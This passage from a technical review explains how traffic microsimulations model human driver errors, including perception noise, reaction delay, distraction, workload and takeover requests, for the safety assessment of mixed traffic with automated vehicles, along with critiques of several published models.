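- Every crash begins with one vehicle's error and threatens exactly one other vehicle. A driver who falls asleep and hits a tree threatens nobody who could escape.
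- Human drivers err as often in mixed traffic as they do now. Granà and colleagues cite studies in which people near platoons of automated vehicles shortened their own headways, so human behaviour may well change.
- *r* and *e* stay the same as the automated share grows.
- All crashes count equally, however severe they are.

Changing one input or assumption at a time shows how much each matters at an automated share of 50 percent.

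| Change to the example | Relative crashes |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.51 |
| Automated vehicles err half as often as people (*r* = 0.5) | 0.64 |
| Automated vehicles err as often as people (*r* = 1) | 0.85 |
| Automated vehicles are no better at escaping (*e* = 0) | 0.60 |
| Human drivers err 10 percent more often in mixed traffic | 0.55 |
| 30 percent of crashes involve only one vehicle | 0.54 |

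The result is most sensitive to *r*, which differs by level of automation. For a Level 4 vehicle, *r* covers hardware and software failures. For a Level 2 vehicle, it must also cover failures by the person supposed to be watching the road, and the formula allows it to be 1 or higher.

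## Making simulated drivers misjudge and react late

A modeller can make simulated drivers err without changing the car-following formula, by giving it wrong or outdated values for the gap and speed difference. A driver who sees a 40 m gap as 48 m, or who responds to speeds from a second ago, brakes too gently or too late.

### Where an error can enter

A driver has to perceive the traffic, decide what to do and then do it, and can make errors at each step. In his Munich doctoral thesis, *Development of Driver Behavior Models for Simulation-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Harth (2025) builds a driver model from separate modules for perception, information processing and action. He argues that a simulation must model the whole chain to recreate the critical situations these errors cause.

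Errors at the three steps change different parts of a microsimulation:

- An error of perception changes what goes into the formula, such as the gap or the speed difference.
- An error of decision changes a rule. A driver who normally waits for a gap of 5 s in oncoming traffic accepts one of 4 s.
- An error of execution changes what comes out. The formula calls for braking at 4 m/s² and the driver brakes at 3 m/s².

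Time lost at any step adds to the reaction delay. Changes of this kind to a driver model can improve safety forecasts. In simulation tests, the model in Bevrani and Chung's *A safety adapted car following model for traffic safety studies* (2012) predicted safety measures better than the generic Gipps model.

### The Human Driver Model

Two of the researchers behind the Intelligent Driver Model later added human limits to it. The result is the Human Driver Model, described in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2006). It works with any formula *f* that calculates acceleration from the gap *s*, the speed *v* and the speed difference Δ*v*.

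The reaction delay *T*′ makes the formula use old values:

$$\dot v(t) = f\big(s(t-T'),\ v(t-T'),\ \Delta v(t-T')\big)$$

The program stores the recent past and looks up the values from *T*′ seconds ago. This delay differs from the desired headway *T*, which describes a driver's style, and from the simulation's time step, though a long time step also acts like a delay. In the team's simulations, a step of 2 s had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 s, while steps below 0.2 s made no difference.

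Two more equations describe what the driver believes about the gap and the speed difference:

$$s^{\text{est}} = s\,e^{V_s w_s} \qquad\qquad \Delta v^{\text{est}} = \Delta v + s\,r_c\,w_{\Delta v}$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_{\Delta v}$ are random numbers that drift independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The team set the relative gap error $V_s$ to 5 percent, so a driver typically judges a 40 m gap to be between 38 and 42 m. Drivers make no error in judging their own speed, because the speedometer shows it.

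The error in the speed difference grows with distance. With $r_c$ = 0.01 per second, its standard deviation is 0.4 m/s at 40 m and 1 m/s at 100 m. The team chose this form because it gives the inverse of the time-to-collision the same uncertainty at every distance, as dividing the equation by *s* shows. A driver whose true time-to-collision is 8 s will typically judge it to be between 7.4 and 8.7 s. If the true value is 100 s, an error of one standard deviation can make the driver believe that the gap is not closing.

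The random numbers drift because people's mistakes last. A driver who overestimates a gap now will probably still overestimate it a second later. At each time step Δ*t* the program calculates

$$w_{\text{new}} = \rho\,w_{\text{old}} + \eta\sqrt{2\Delta t/\tau}, \qquad \rho = \exp(-\Delta t/\tau)$$

where *ρ* is the share of the old error that remains, *η* is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *τ* is the persistence time, here 20 s. With steps of 0.1 s, a driver keeps 99.5 percent of the old error and adds a small random change. After 20 s about 37 percent of the original error remains on average. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

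The table applies these errors to the example from the start of the report, in which a car travels at 25 m/s, 40 m behind its leader.

| Situation | What the driver perceives | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, no error | 40 m, not closing | −0.29 m/s² |
| Equal speeds, gap overestimated by 5% | 42 m, not closing | −0.20 m/s² |
| Equal speeds, gap overestimated by 20% | 48 m, not closing | about 0 |
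| Leader 5 m/s slower, no error | 40 m, closing at 5 m/s | −4.4 m/s² |
| Leader 5 m/s slower, speed difference underestimated by one standard deviation | 40 m, closing at 4.6 m/s | −4.0 m/s² |
| Leader 5 m/s slower, driver has not yet reacted | 40 m, not closing | −0.29 m/s² |

The driver who sees 48 m has no reason to slow down and stays at 40 m, an ordinary following distance, so the mistake does little harm by itself. If the leader then braked at 4 m/s² and the follower did nothing, they would collide after 4.5 s, compared with 4.9 s for a 48 m gap. With the team's settings, a driver overestimates a gap by 20 percent or more only about once in 7,500 moments. The case in the last row is far more dangerous because the driver barely slows, whereas the formula would give firm braking if it used current information.

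### Anticipation hides the errors

Real drivers get away with slow reactions partly because they think ahead. On German freeways in dense traffic the most common headways are 0.9 to 1 s, about the same as a typical reaction time, and some drivers keep only 0.3 s. Treiber and colleagues therefore let their drivers correct for the delay:

$$s' = s^{\text{est}} - T'\,\Delta v^{\text{est}} \qquad\qquad v' = v + T'\,\dot v$$

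All the values on the right are *T*′ seconds old. A driver with a 1 s delay who saw a 40 m gap closing at 5 m/s assumes that it is now 35 m. This holds if neither car has changed speed since, but not if the leader has just started to brake, so anticipation helps least in the situation that most often matters for rear-end crashes.

The drivers can also respond to several vehicles ahead, in which case the formula adds up the braking each would cause. The team simulated 100 cars following a leader that slowed gently from 15.3 to 14 m/s, with the estimation errors switched off. The slowdown died out along the line for reaction times up to 0.8 s when drivers watched only the car ahead, and up to 1.3 s when they watched five cars. Longer reaction times made the slowdown grow from car to car, but crashes began only above 1.8 s, longer than the headway of 1.68 s.

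When the simulation included reaction delay, errors and anticipation, the jams looked much like those of the error-free Intelligent Driver Model. This explains why error-free models forecast traffic flow well. It also makes the size of human error hard to estimate by calibrating to flows and speeds, because drivers who make mistakes and compensate for them can produce nearly the same traffic as drivers who make none. A safety study needs other data to distinguish the two.

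### Models built to crash

Treiber and colleagues wanted to explain why traffic is so stable. Other researchers add errors to produce crashes so they can test devices that prevent them.

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2008), in *Development and Validation of an Errorable Car-Following Driver Model*, started from a field test in which 78 people drove instrumented cars for four weeks each and covered 83,000 miles. They fitted a model of normal car-following to these data and added three kinds of error:

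- Drivers notice a speed difference only in steps, because people cannot detect changes in speed smaller than about 5 to 20 percent.
- Drivers are sometimes distracted. The gap and speeds they perceive then freeze at the last values, and so does their foot on the pedal, until the distraction ends.
- Drivers react with a delay that grows to a random length, drops back to zero and starts growing again, a pattern the team found in the recorded driving.

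No single error was meant to cause a crash on its own. A crash happens when, for example, the lead driver brakes while the driver behind is distracted. The team simulated about eight million miles and got 25 crashes. They reported a rate of 272 per 100 million miles, although 25 crashes in eight million miles would be about 313. The real rate of comparable crashes in 2005 was about 120, less than half the simulated rate.

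Yang and colleagues suggest that their simulated drivers lacked the prompts that help real drivers avoid crashes, such as brake lights or a shout from a passenger. Their definition of distraction probably contributed too. They counted a driver as distracted whenever the recorded speed differed from the model's prediction by more than one standard deviation. If the deviations were normally distributed, this rule would count a fully attentive driver as distracted about a third of the time. They also estimated how often and how long people are distracted using about 100 minutes of data from each of ten drivers. The official US crash totals used for comparison leave out minor collisions not reported to the police, whereas a simulation counts every contact.

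The University of Minnesota's *Enhanced Micro-Simulation Models for Accurate Safety Assessment* describes a similar project to build a car-following model that permits collisions and includes perceptual thresholds, errors of judgement and varying reaction times. Saifuzzaman's *Incorporating risk taking and driver errors in car-following models* ties driver errors in the Gipps model and the Intelligent Driver Model to the difficulty of the driving task, an idea related to workload models.

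### Drivers who wake up in an emergency

The platooning study mentioned in the previous section, *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025), makes it too easy for its simulated human drivers to avoid crashes. It gives them the same error sizes as the Human Driver Model and a reaction delay of 0.9 s, chosen by trying several values on 100 pairs of vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. But when the time-to-collision falls below 3.6 s, the delay disappears and the driver immediately brakes at 8 m/s².

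That rule makes a rear-end crash almost impossible. To match the leader's speed from a time-to-collision of 3.6 s, a driver must brake at the closing speed divided by 7.2 s, which is only 3.5 m/s² even at a closing speed of 25 m/s. The simulated drivers therefore react late in routine driving but always brake in time to avoid a crash. Yang and colleagues did not use such a rule, and their simulation produced too many crashes. Real drivers presumably fall somewhere between these two models, and researchers designing a safety study have to decide where.

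In this model, a human driver in a connected car stops misjudging only when the car ahead is also connected, so few drivers benefit when connected cars are rare. In every simulation, half the connected cars were automated and half were human-driven, in random order. If 20 percent of all vehicles are connected, only about 2 percent of human drivers are in a connected car behind another one. If 80 percent are connected, about 53 percent of human drivers are in that position.

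The study doesn't show how much safety the human correction adds, because it didn't run the same traffic with the correction switched off. With 80 percent of vehicles connected, automated cars that could form platoons by radio reduced their largest spacing error by 16.9 percent, compared with automated cars using ordinary adaptive cruise control. But both versions had the same share of connected human drivers, so the comparison measures the effect of the automated cars' controllers.

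Anyone reusing the model should take the equations from Treiber and colleagues, because the versions printed in the platooning study contain two errors. The drift equation lacks a minus sign in its exponent, which would make drivers' errors grow without limit. The speed-difference error is multiplied by the true difference instead of being added to it, so a driver travelling at the same speed as the leader would never misjudge the difference.

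### Misjudging gaps at intersections

In car-following, a driver can correct an error as the gap visibly shrinks, but a driver at an intersection without signals makes one decision and cannot take it back. Suppose a driver needs a gap of 5 s to turn, and an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h is 62 m away. The car will arrive in 4.5 s, so the driver should wait. If the driver overestimates the distance by 12 percent, the car seems to be 70 m and 5 s away, and the driver pulls out.

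Berkhahn, Kleiber and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Dynamics at Intersections Subject to Random Misperception*, simulated drivers who misperceive traffic at single-lane intersections without signals. The drivers' errors can follow the same drifting process as in the Human Driver Model, and some lead to collisions. The team counted accidents and collided vehicles and measured how much traffic got through. They simulated fleets in which all drivers err alike, and fleets with different error sizes to represent a mix of human drivers and automated vehicles.

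Their simulations reproduce a trade-off between safety and efficiency. A larger safety margin keeps more misjudgements from causing accidents, but drivers then turn down gaps they could have used, and queues grow. A planner can ask how much shorter the margins of automated vehicles could be for the same number of accidents. The group's interest came partly from insurance, where there are no accident records for future traffic. *Modeling Traffic Accidents Caused by Random Misperception* (Kleiber, 2018) introduced an earlier version by way of the classical approach in motor insurance.

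A driver may also fail to see another vehicle until it is very close. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) describes a test in which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can detect others only within 10 m and reacts after 0.5 s. It covers 7 m before it begins to brake. Stopping in the remaining 3 m would require a deceleration of about 32 m/s², several times what tyres can deliver. Even with no delay, stopping within 10 m would require 9.6 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, so the short detection range is the main cause of the crash. The test is a demonstration and does not estimate how often such crashes happen.

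### Deviations with a heavy tail

The models so far assume that errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested that assumption on trajectories recorded in the United States, Europe and China. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 s ahead and the expected spread around that prediction, then divided each vehicle's deviation from the prediction by the expected spread. A result of 5 means that the driver's acceleration or braking differed from the prediction by five times the typical amount.

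The probability *δ* that a deviation exceeds a size *σ* followed what the team calls a shifted power law:

$$\delta = \left(1+\frac{|\sigma|}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

The scale *a* is positive and the exponent *k* is negative. Extreme deviations occur more often the further *k* is from zero. With *a* fixed at 5, the average *k* was −0.210 for human drivers and −0.209 for automated vehicles. The table uses *a* = 5 and *k* = −0.21.

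| Size of deviation | Shifted power law | Gaussian, spread 1 | Gaussian, spread 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 2 | 20% | 4.6% | 36% |
| more than 5 | 3.7% | 0.00006% | 2.3% |
| more than 10 | 0.5% | practically never | 0.0005% |
| more than 20 | 0.05% | practically never | practically never |

Chen and colleagues compared their law with a Gaussian of spread 1 and found that the Gaussian understated the frequency of deviations above 5 by a factor of about 70,000 on average. Much of that factor arises because the network underestimated the spread. A shifted power law with these values has a standard deviation of about 2.2, whereas it would be 1 if the network had predicted the spread correctly. A Gaussian with a spread of 2.2 does reasonably well at 5, but the power law gives about a thousand times as many deviations above 10. The tail is therefore heavy, but less so than the published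 factor suggests.

The team then put both distributions into a traffic simulation that set each vehicle's acceleration at every step to the network's prediction plus a random deviation.

| Crashes per million miles | Gaussian, spread 1 | Shifted power law | Real baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, German highways | 0 in 35.3 million miles | 3.1 | about 2 |
| Automated vehicles, Waymo data | significantly below the baseline | 1.3 | 0.6–1.0 |

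At the baseline rate, 35.3 million miles should contain about 70 crashes, so Gaussian noise of this size clearly produces too few. The power law comes much closer, and the team did not adjust it to match crash records. But this agreement is based on very few crashes. The published test statistics imply about four for human drivers and eight for automated vehicles in the power-law runs. Four crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.9 and 8 per million miles.

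The team also reports that automated vehicles crashed significantly less often than human drivers. The automated vehicles had eight crashes over about five times as many miles as the human drivers, who had four, but chance alone would produce such a difference roughly one time in eight. The human baseline is also a US average for all roads, while the simulation used German motorways, and motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile.

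The law describes how far drivers deviate but not why. A crash in this simulation comes from an unlucky series of accelerations, so the simulation can't show whether a warning to a distracted driver would have helped. The near-equal exponents are the most useful finding for mixed traffic because they suggest that automated vehicles also make sudden, unpredicted movements. However, most of the automated-vehicle data came from cars with adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance.

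### Choosing the size and duration of errors

Reaction time is the easiest value to choose because experiments have measured it. Kuang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *How Does the Driver's Perception Reaction Time Affect the Performances of Crash Surrogate Measures?*, use a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.92 s and a standard deviation of 0.28 s for rear-end situations. For crossing and lane-change situations, they cite a mean of 1.3 s and a standard deviation of 0.6 s. The 0.9 s that Mu and colleagues fitted to freeway trajectories is close to the rear-end value. A modeller should draw from the whole distribution, because a fixed average leaves out the roughly one driver in a hundred who takes longer than 1.8 s.

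Kuang and colleagues put the reaction time *R* into the safety measure and left the simulated driver unchanged. The required deceleration becomes

$$DRAC_R = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,(TTC-R)}$$

For a car 6 m behind a leader and closing at 5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.92 s raises the required deceleration from 2.1 to 8.9 m/s², close to an emergency stop. About 15 percent of drivers would take longer than the available 1.2 s to react and would hit the leader before braking. On an Australian motorway, adding reaction time to the measure raised the share of variation in rear-end crash counts it explained from 45 to 58 percent. Two other measures also improved. The method takes little extra work for a modeller who already has error-free trajectories, but the other simulated drivers never respond to the late braking.

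Values for misjudgement are less certain. The 5 percent gap error and the 0.01 per second in the Human Driver Model are reasonable starting points, but a modeller should at least halve and double them to see whether the result changes. How long an error persists matters as much as its size. If a program draws a new 5 percent error every 0.1 s, the average error over one second is only about 1.6 percent. If the error never fades, some simulated drivers always follow too closely, which is a driving style rather than a misjudgement. Treiber and colleagues found that replacing the drifting errors with uncorrelated noise barely changed the jams, so a modeller cannot use traffic-flow data to detect a badly chosen persistence time.

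Some symptoms do show that the errors are wrong:

| What the simulation shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No crashes in tens of millions of miles | Errors too small or too short, Gaussian tails, or an emergency rule that always rescues the driver |
| Several times the real crash rate | Errors too long or too frequent, or drivers who never notice danger in time |
| Small slowdowns that grow into stop-and-go waves along a line of cars | Reaction delay too long for the amount of anticipation |
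| Hard braking when the leader's speed is steady | Too much noise in the perceived speed difference |

At two crashes per million miles, a simulation has to cover about 50 million miles to collect 100 crashes and estimate the crash rate to within 20 percent. If modellers adjust the noise until the crash rate of an all-human fleet matches the records, the match is no longer evidence that the model is right. They then need another test, such as whether the simulation also reproduces the recorded mix of crash types.

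In mixed traffic, automated vehicles need their own error values. Treiber and colleagues propose simulating cars with adaptive cruise control using the plain Intelligent Driver Model, and human drivers using the Human Driver Model. This is convenient but assumes the automated cars make no errors. With Berkhahn and colleagues' mixed fleets, a modeller can give automated vehicles small errors instead.

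## Modelling distraction, workload and the return of control to a driver

The models in the previous section draw perception errors at random, and the typical size of an error does not depend on what the driver is doing. A driver texting in dense traffic typically misjudges a gap by the same 5 percent as one watching the road. Other models calculate the error from a cause, such as a phone, a car cutting in or an automated system handing back control. They suit mixed traffic because automation changes the causes. Drivers with less to do may stop paying attention, and they have a new task, taking over in a hurry.

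Most tools have the user specify driver errors directly and do not model their causes. PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter driver error*, for example, describes VISSIM settings that make a driver drift sideways while distracted or misjudge other vehicles' speeds for a time. Some researchers measure the effect of one distraction and put the result into a simulation. *Car following and microscopic traffic simulation under distracted driving* reports fitting the Intelligent Driver Model and the older GM model to the driving of people who phoned or texted in a driving simulator. The drivers responded less to the car ahead while talking on the phone, and less still while texting. *Modeling the Imperfect Driver* (2018) adds several types of distraction, and reaction times that vary with the situation, to the Human Driver Model. Values fitted to texting work well for questions about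 texting, but they give no basis for calculating what happens when a lorry merges in front of a texting driver.

### The errors a driver model has to contain

Siebke, Mai and Prokop (2023), in *What Do Traffic Simulations Have to Provide for Virtual Road Safety Assessment?*, reviewed how human error leads to crashes and which causes of error a driver model must include. They applied the error types of Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three levels of behaviour. People perform practised actions almost automatically, apply known rules in familiar situations, and reason through unfamiliar ones. Errors at the first level are slips and lapses, in which a person carries out a good plan badly. Errors at the other two levels are mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. The table gives a driving example of each.

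| Level | Example of an error | What a simulation needs to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | The driver looks at the radio and misses the car ahead braking | Where the driver is looking and how much attention each task takes |
| Rule-based | The driver accepts a gap that is normally long enough, but the oncoming car is speeding | A step that recognises situations and sometimes recognises the wrong one |
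| Knowledge-based | The car demands a takeover for a reason the driver doesn't understand, and the driver swerves when braking was safer | A choice between several actions under time pressure |

Siebke, Mai and Prokop argue that a model should reproduce these causes and mechanisms because this makes it more realistic and easier to inspect. The German report *Taxonomy of driver errors*, which also uses Rasmussen's types, gives a further reason by describing most crashes as the result of normal driving behaviour that the driver did not adapt to the situation. A glance at the speedometer is usually harmless but can cause a crash if the car ahead brakes at that moment. On this view, a simulation needs realistic glances and traffic, and some crashes will then occur without any special "error" event.

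In his doctoral thesis, *Are We Ready Yet?*, Siebke (2024) found that no existing driver model had all the necessary functions. He therefore developed his own, the Driver Reaction Model (DReaM), and used it to assess an automatic emergency braking system for city streets.

### From overload to a late reaction

*A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation* (van Lint and Calvert, 2018) divides the simulated driver into two layers. The upper layer is an ordinary car-following formula that would never produce a crash if it had perfect information. The lower layer tracks the driver's mental load and supplies the upper layer with a reaction time and a distorted view of the traffic. Because the layers are separate, a modeller can combine almost any car-following formula with almost any theory of attention.

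At each time step, the lower layer works as follows:

1. Every task has a demand, the mental effort it requires. The unit is the capacity of an average driver, so a demand of 1 takes up everything such a driver has. Following a car demands more as the headway shrinks.
2. The program adds up the demands of all tasks, including a phone call or an accident at the roadside, and divides the total by the capacity of this particular driver. The result is the driver's saturation.
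3. Saturation determines situation awareness, a term from the engineer Mica Endsley for how well a person notices, understands and anticipates what is happening. Too much demand lowers it.
4. Lower awareness lengthens the reaction time and distorts the perceived gap and speed difference.
5. The driver may compensate, for example by slowing down or leaving a longer headway.

Endsley's three parts of awareness can fail separately. A driver behind a lorry can't see the traffic beyond it but may understand everything that is visible. In heavy rain, a driver notices the cars ahead but has trouble judging their distance. The simplest versions of the model still use a single number for all three.

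Van Lint and Calvert did not specify the exact curves. A worked example can use the values in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles* (Calvert, van Arem and van Lint, 2020), with straight lines connecting the points in each row.

| Relationship | Points |
|---|---|
| Headway → demand of car-following | 0 s → 1.0; 0.6 s → 0.8; 2.0 s → 0.6; 4.0 s and more → 0.4 |
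| Saturation → awareness | 0 → 0.5; from 0.5 to 0.8 → 1.0; 2.0 and more → 0.5 |

Awareness also drops when saturation is below 0.5, because drivers with little to do become inattentive. With *SA* for awareness, the last step of the calculation is

$$\tau = 0.6 + 1.4\,(1-SA) \qquad s^{\text{perceived}} = SA\cdot s \qquad \Delta v^{\text{perceived}} = SA\cdot \Delta v$$

where *τ* is the reaction time in seconds, *s* the gap and Δ*v* the speed difference.

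Suppose a driver follows another car at 25 m/s with a gap of 25 m. The 1 s headway gives car-following a demand of 0.8 − 0.2 × (0.4/1.4) ≈ 0.74. Saturation is below 0.8, the point where awareness begins to fall, so the driver is fully aware and reacts in 0.6 s. If the driver then picks up a phone, and the modeller gives this task a demand of 0.6, saturation rises to 1.34. Awareness drops to 1 − 0.5 × (1.34 − 0.8)/1.2 ≈ 0.77, and the reaction time becomes 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.23 ≈ 0.92 s.

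The last column of the next table shows what happens if the leader makes an emergency stop and the follower, after the delay, brakes just as hard. The gap then shrinks by 25 m for every second of reaction time.

| Driver | Saturation | Awareness | Reaction time | Perceived gap | Distance left when both cars stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.60 s | 25 m | 10 m |
| Extra task of 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 0.92 s | 19 m | 2 m |
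| Extra task of 0.6, capacity 10% lower | 1.49 | 0.71 | 1.00 s | 18 m | collision |
| Extra task of 1.2 | 1.94 | 0.52 | 1.27 s | 13 m | collision |

The same phone use is harmless for one driver but causes a very slight collision for another whose capacity is a tenth lower. Random perception errors could also produce different outcomes for different drivers, but here the modeller can trace the difference to the drivers' capacity.

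In these equations, all the added risk comes from the delay. The misperception makes the simulated driver brake harder than they would with correct information. The driver underestimates the gap and the closing speed by the same percentage, so the perceived time-to-collision is correct, but the gap looks too short for the desired headway. A modeller who wants distracted drivers to overlook danger has to reverse the sign of the error, which the framework allows, or let drivers underestimate only the closing speed.

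The points in the table above are a better basis for rebuilding the model than the formulas in the accepted manuscript. The formulas that connect the car-following points make demand rise with headway within each segment, and the manuscript's braking term swaps the desired and actual gaps. The simulated drivers in the results behave as the points imply.

### BMW's driver model starts with the eyes

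BMW has taken a more detailed approach with its Stochastic Cognitive Model, which it uses to estimate the safety of automated driving functions before they go on sale. *Prospective safety assessment of highly automated driving functions using stochastic traffic simulation*, by Wang, Fahrenkrog and colleagues, describes five parts that work in sequence. The first determines where the driver is looking and what they see. The second combines this with memory to recognise the situation, and the third chooses a response, with some random variation. The fourth breaks the response down into actions such as braking, steering and signalling, and the fifth turns these into pedal positions and a steering angle.

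In this model, a driver can react only to what the eyes have taken in. People see sharply only in a spot about 2 to 4 degrees wide, but movement at the edge of vision attracts the eyes. BMW's *Modeling driver behavior in critical traffic scenarios for the safety assessment* (2023) gives the time this takes as the sum of three parts: the delay before the eyes start to move, the movement itself, and 50 milliseconds before the brain can use the new image. The first two grow with the angle *φ* in degrees, and together they come to

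$$t = 313\ \text{ms} + 5.79\ \text{ms}\times\varphi$$

A driver whose eyes are 30 degrees away from a braking car needs about 490 ms to look at it. At 25 m/s, the driver's own car travels 12 m in that time, before the driver has begun to judge the situation or move a foot. The formula gives up to 834 ms for 90 degrees. In a test-track study with obstacles that appeared unexpectedly, people took between 182 and 819 ms.

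Wang and colleagues used the model to compare human drivers with an automated driving function on a simulated motorway. In one scenario, three cars in a row approached an obstacle in the middle lane. The human drivers had nine ways of braking, swerving and changing lanes, and people take longer to decide when they have more options. Some hit the obstacle because the car in front had hidden it until too late. Others swerved into a car in the next lane that they hadn't checked for. Across 40,000 runs, the three cars got through without a crash 29.9 percent of the time with human drivers and 58.2 percent with the automated function. In a second scenario, cars approached the end of a traffic jam, and the automated function cut accidents by 28 to 49 percent, depending on the traffic.

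These gains depend on generous assumptions about the automated vehicle, which sees in every direction at once, measures speeds accurately and always picks the action most likely to be safe. It also has no failures of its own, so the comparison measures the effect of removing human limits on seeing and deciding without adding any new source of error.

### Testing the model against three near-crashes

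BMW's engineers tested the driver model on three dangerous situations that the company's test drivers had met in real traffic, none of which ended in a crash. In the first, a car illegally overtook on the right and cut in front of the test driver, and both then had to brake for a slow vehicle. In the second, the car ahead braked hard in a traffic jam. In the third, the test driver had looked away while approaching a much slower car. The engineers recreated each situation and ran it 2,000 times, drawing a new set of driver characteristics for every run.

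| | Cut-in | Braking in a jam | Driver looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers who crashed | 57 (2.8%) | 9 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Real driver's braking | 8.8 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Simulated drivers' braking | weaker in every run | stronger among those who crashed | 6.7–7.4 m/s² |
| Median reaction time, crashed / not crashed | 1.6 s / 0.6 s | 3.1 s / 1.7 s | – |

In the jam, all nine simulated drivers who crashed had looked away after the car ahead started to brake, for a median of 1.5 s. Those who avoided a crash despite looking away had done so for a median of 0.8 s. In the cut-in, 46 percent of the drivers who crashed were looking at the instrument panel just after the other car signalled, compared with 15 percent of those who did not crash. In the third situation, the engineers controlled the simulated drivers' eyes until the point when the real driver had looked up. The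 simulated drivers then braked after 0.4 to 1.2 s, and the real driver after 0.7 s.

The engineers conclude that the model can reproduce how inattention leads to collisions. The evidence from the jam supports this conclusion, but the evidence from the cut-in is weaker than it looks, because three quarters of the simulated drivers who crashed had reacted faster than the real driver, who didn't crash. The real driver reacted late but avoided a collision by braking at 8.8 m/s², harder than any simulated driver did. Weak simulated braking, as well as badly timed glances, therefore probably caused many of the 57 crashes. In the third situation, every simulated driver braked harder than the real one. The engineers ask whether the model's braking needs more work.

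The test also cannot check the crash rate, because each real situation happened to only one driver. Nobody knows whether 2.8 percent of real drivers would have crashed in that cut-in. BMW's engineers propose testing this in driving-simulator studies, where many people can face the same situation. So far, there is better evidence for the model's gaze behaviour than for its crash counts, but the instrument panel is the only thing that distracts a simulated driver.

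### When the driver only watches

Calvert and colleagues extended the Delft framework to vehicles that do part of the driving. The automated system takes over some tasks and performs them with a delay of 0.1 s and no overload. Supervising it still takes effort, so the driver keeps a fraction of the normal car-following demand. The team uses fractions it calls arbitrary: 85 percent at Levels 1 and 2, 50 percent at Level 3, and 25 percent at Levels 4 and 5.

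In the example with a 1 s headway, demand falls from 0.74 to 0.63 at Level 2 and to 0.37 at Level 3. Because 0.37 is below the threshold of 0.5, the Level 3 driver becomes somewhat inattentive, with an awareness of 0.87. The modelled Level 2 driver stays fully aware, although real drivers may well use the spare capacity to look at something else.

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, simulate a driver who divides visual attention between the road and a search task on a screen. While the driver looks at the screen, the estimate of the car's position becomes less certain, and at some point looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the search. When lane-centring assistance is on, the driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty, so the glances at the screen become longer. These longer glances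 were not programmed in but emerged through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and keeps those that earn the most reward.

The model also predicts longer glances on straight roads than in bends. Its predictions matched laboratory data on how speed and screen design affect glances, and data from ordinary driving on how glances change with lane assistance. It covers steering, speed and attention but leaves out hazard detection and emergency reactions, so it can't produce crash rates by itself. A modeller could correct the Delft framework's assumption about Level 2 drivers by using the model's glance lengths as an input to a traffic simulation.

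### Simulating a request to take over

When an automated system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take back control. Calvert and colleagues treat this request as an extra task. Its demand jumps to 1.2, more than an average driver's whole capacity, and then falls in a straight line to zero as the driver gets used to being in charge:

$$TD_{\text{takeover}}(t) = 1.2\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

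Here *t* is the time since the request and *T* is the time the driver needs to settle in. The last row of the worked example, with an extra task of 1.2, therefore also describes a driver at the moment of a request, and the row with 0.6 describes the same driver halfway through settling in.

In the first of two demonstrations, a Level 2 car followed a vehicle that made an emergency stop. The automated system braked at first but handed control to the driver when the required braking became too hard. The driver could not swerve. The table shows the lowest time-to-collision at three traffic volumes, along with a run in which a person drove from the start.

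| Traffic per lane | Headway | Lowest time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| 900 vehicles an hour | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 1,200 vehicles an hour | 3.0 s | 0.9 s |
| 1,500 vehicles an hour | 2.4 s | collision |
| 1,500 vehicles an hour, no automation | 2.4 s | 1.5 s |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because only the takeover differs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In these settings awareness never falls below 0.5, so no driver's reaction time can exceed 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.3 s. If both cars had braked equally hard, a 1.3 s delay would have taken up only about half of the 2.4 s headway. The collision must therefore also depend on when the system disengaged and how the car-following formula brakes.

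The limit of 1.3 s is also low compared with experimental results. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which drivers took 2.72 s on average to respond to a takeover request, with studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Drivers with a handheld device took 1.33 s longer. Part of the difference arises because the Delft figure leaves out the time taken to move the foot to the pedal, and because people take longer when they have more time. Even so, a model in which no driver needs more than 1.3 s excludes most of the takeovers that should concern a safety analyst.

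In the second demonstration, traffic was heavy, at 2,200 vehicles an hour, and every automated car handed back control at the same spot, as it might where lane markings are missing. Although nothing blocked the road, each driver taking over underestimated the gap ahead and braked sharply, which sent a wave of congestion backwards. As the share of automated cars rose from 10 to 100 percent, more waves formed and trips took longer. Calvert and colleagues warn that these results only illustrate how the framework works. The drivers braked sharply because the model was set up to make unaware drivers underestimate gaps. If they overestimated gaps instead, the same takeovers would disturb traffic less but leave less room for a sudden stop.

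### Time to control and safe time budget

Researchers usually judge a takeover by comparing two times, both counted from the warning. The takeover time runs until the driver first acts, for example by touching the brake, and the time budget runs until the system reaches its limit. They count the takeover as safe if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget. But a driver can touch the brake in time and still press it too late or too weakly to avoid a crash.

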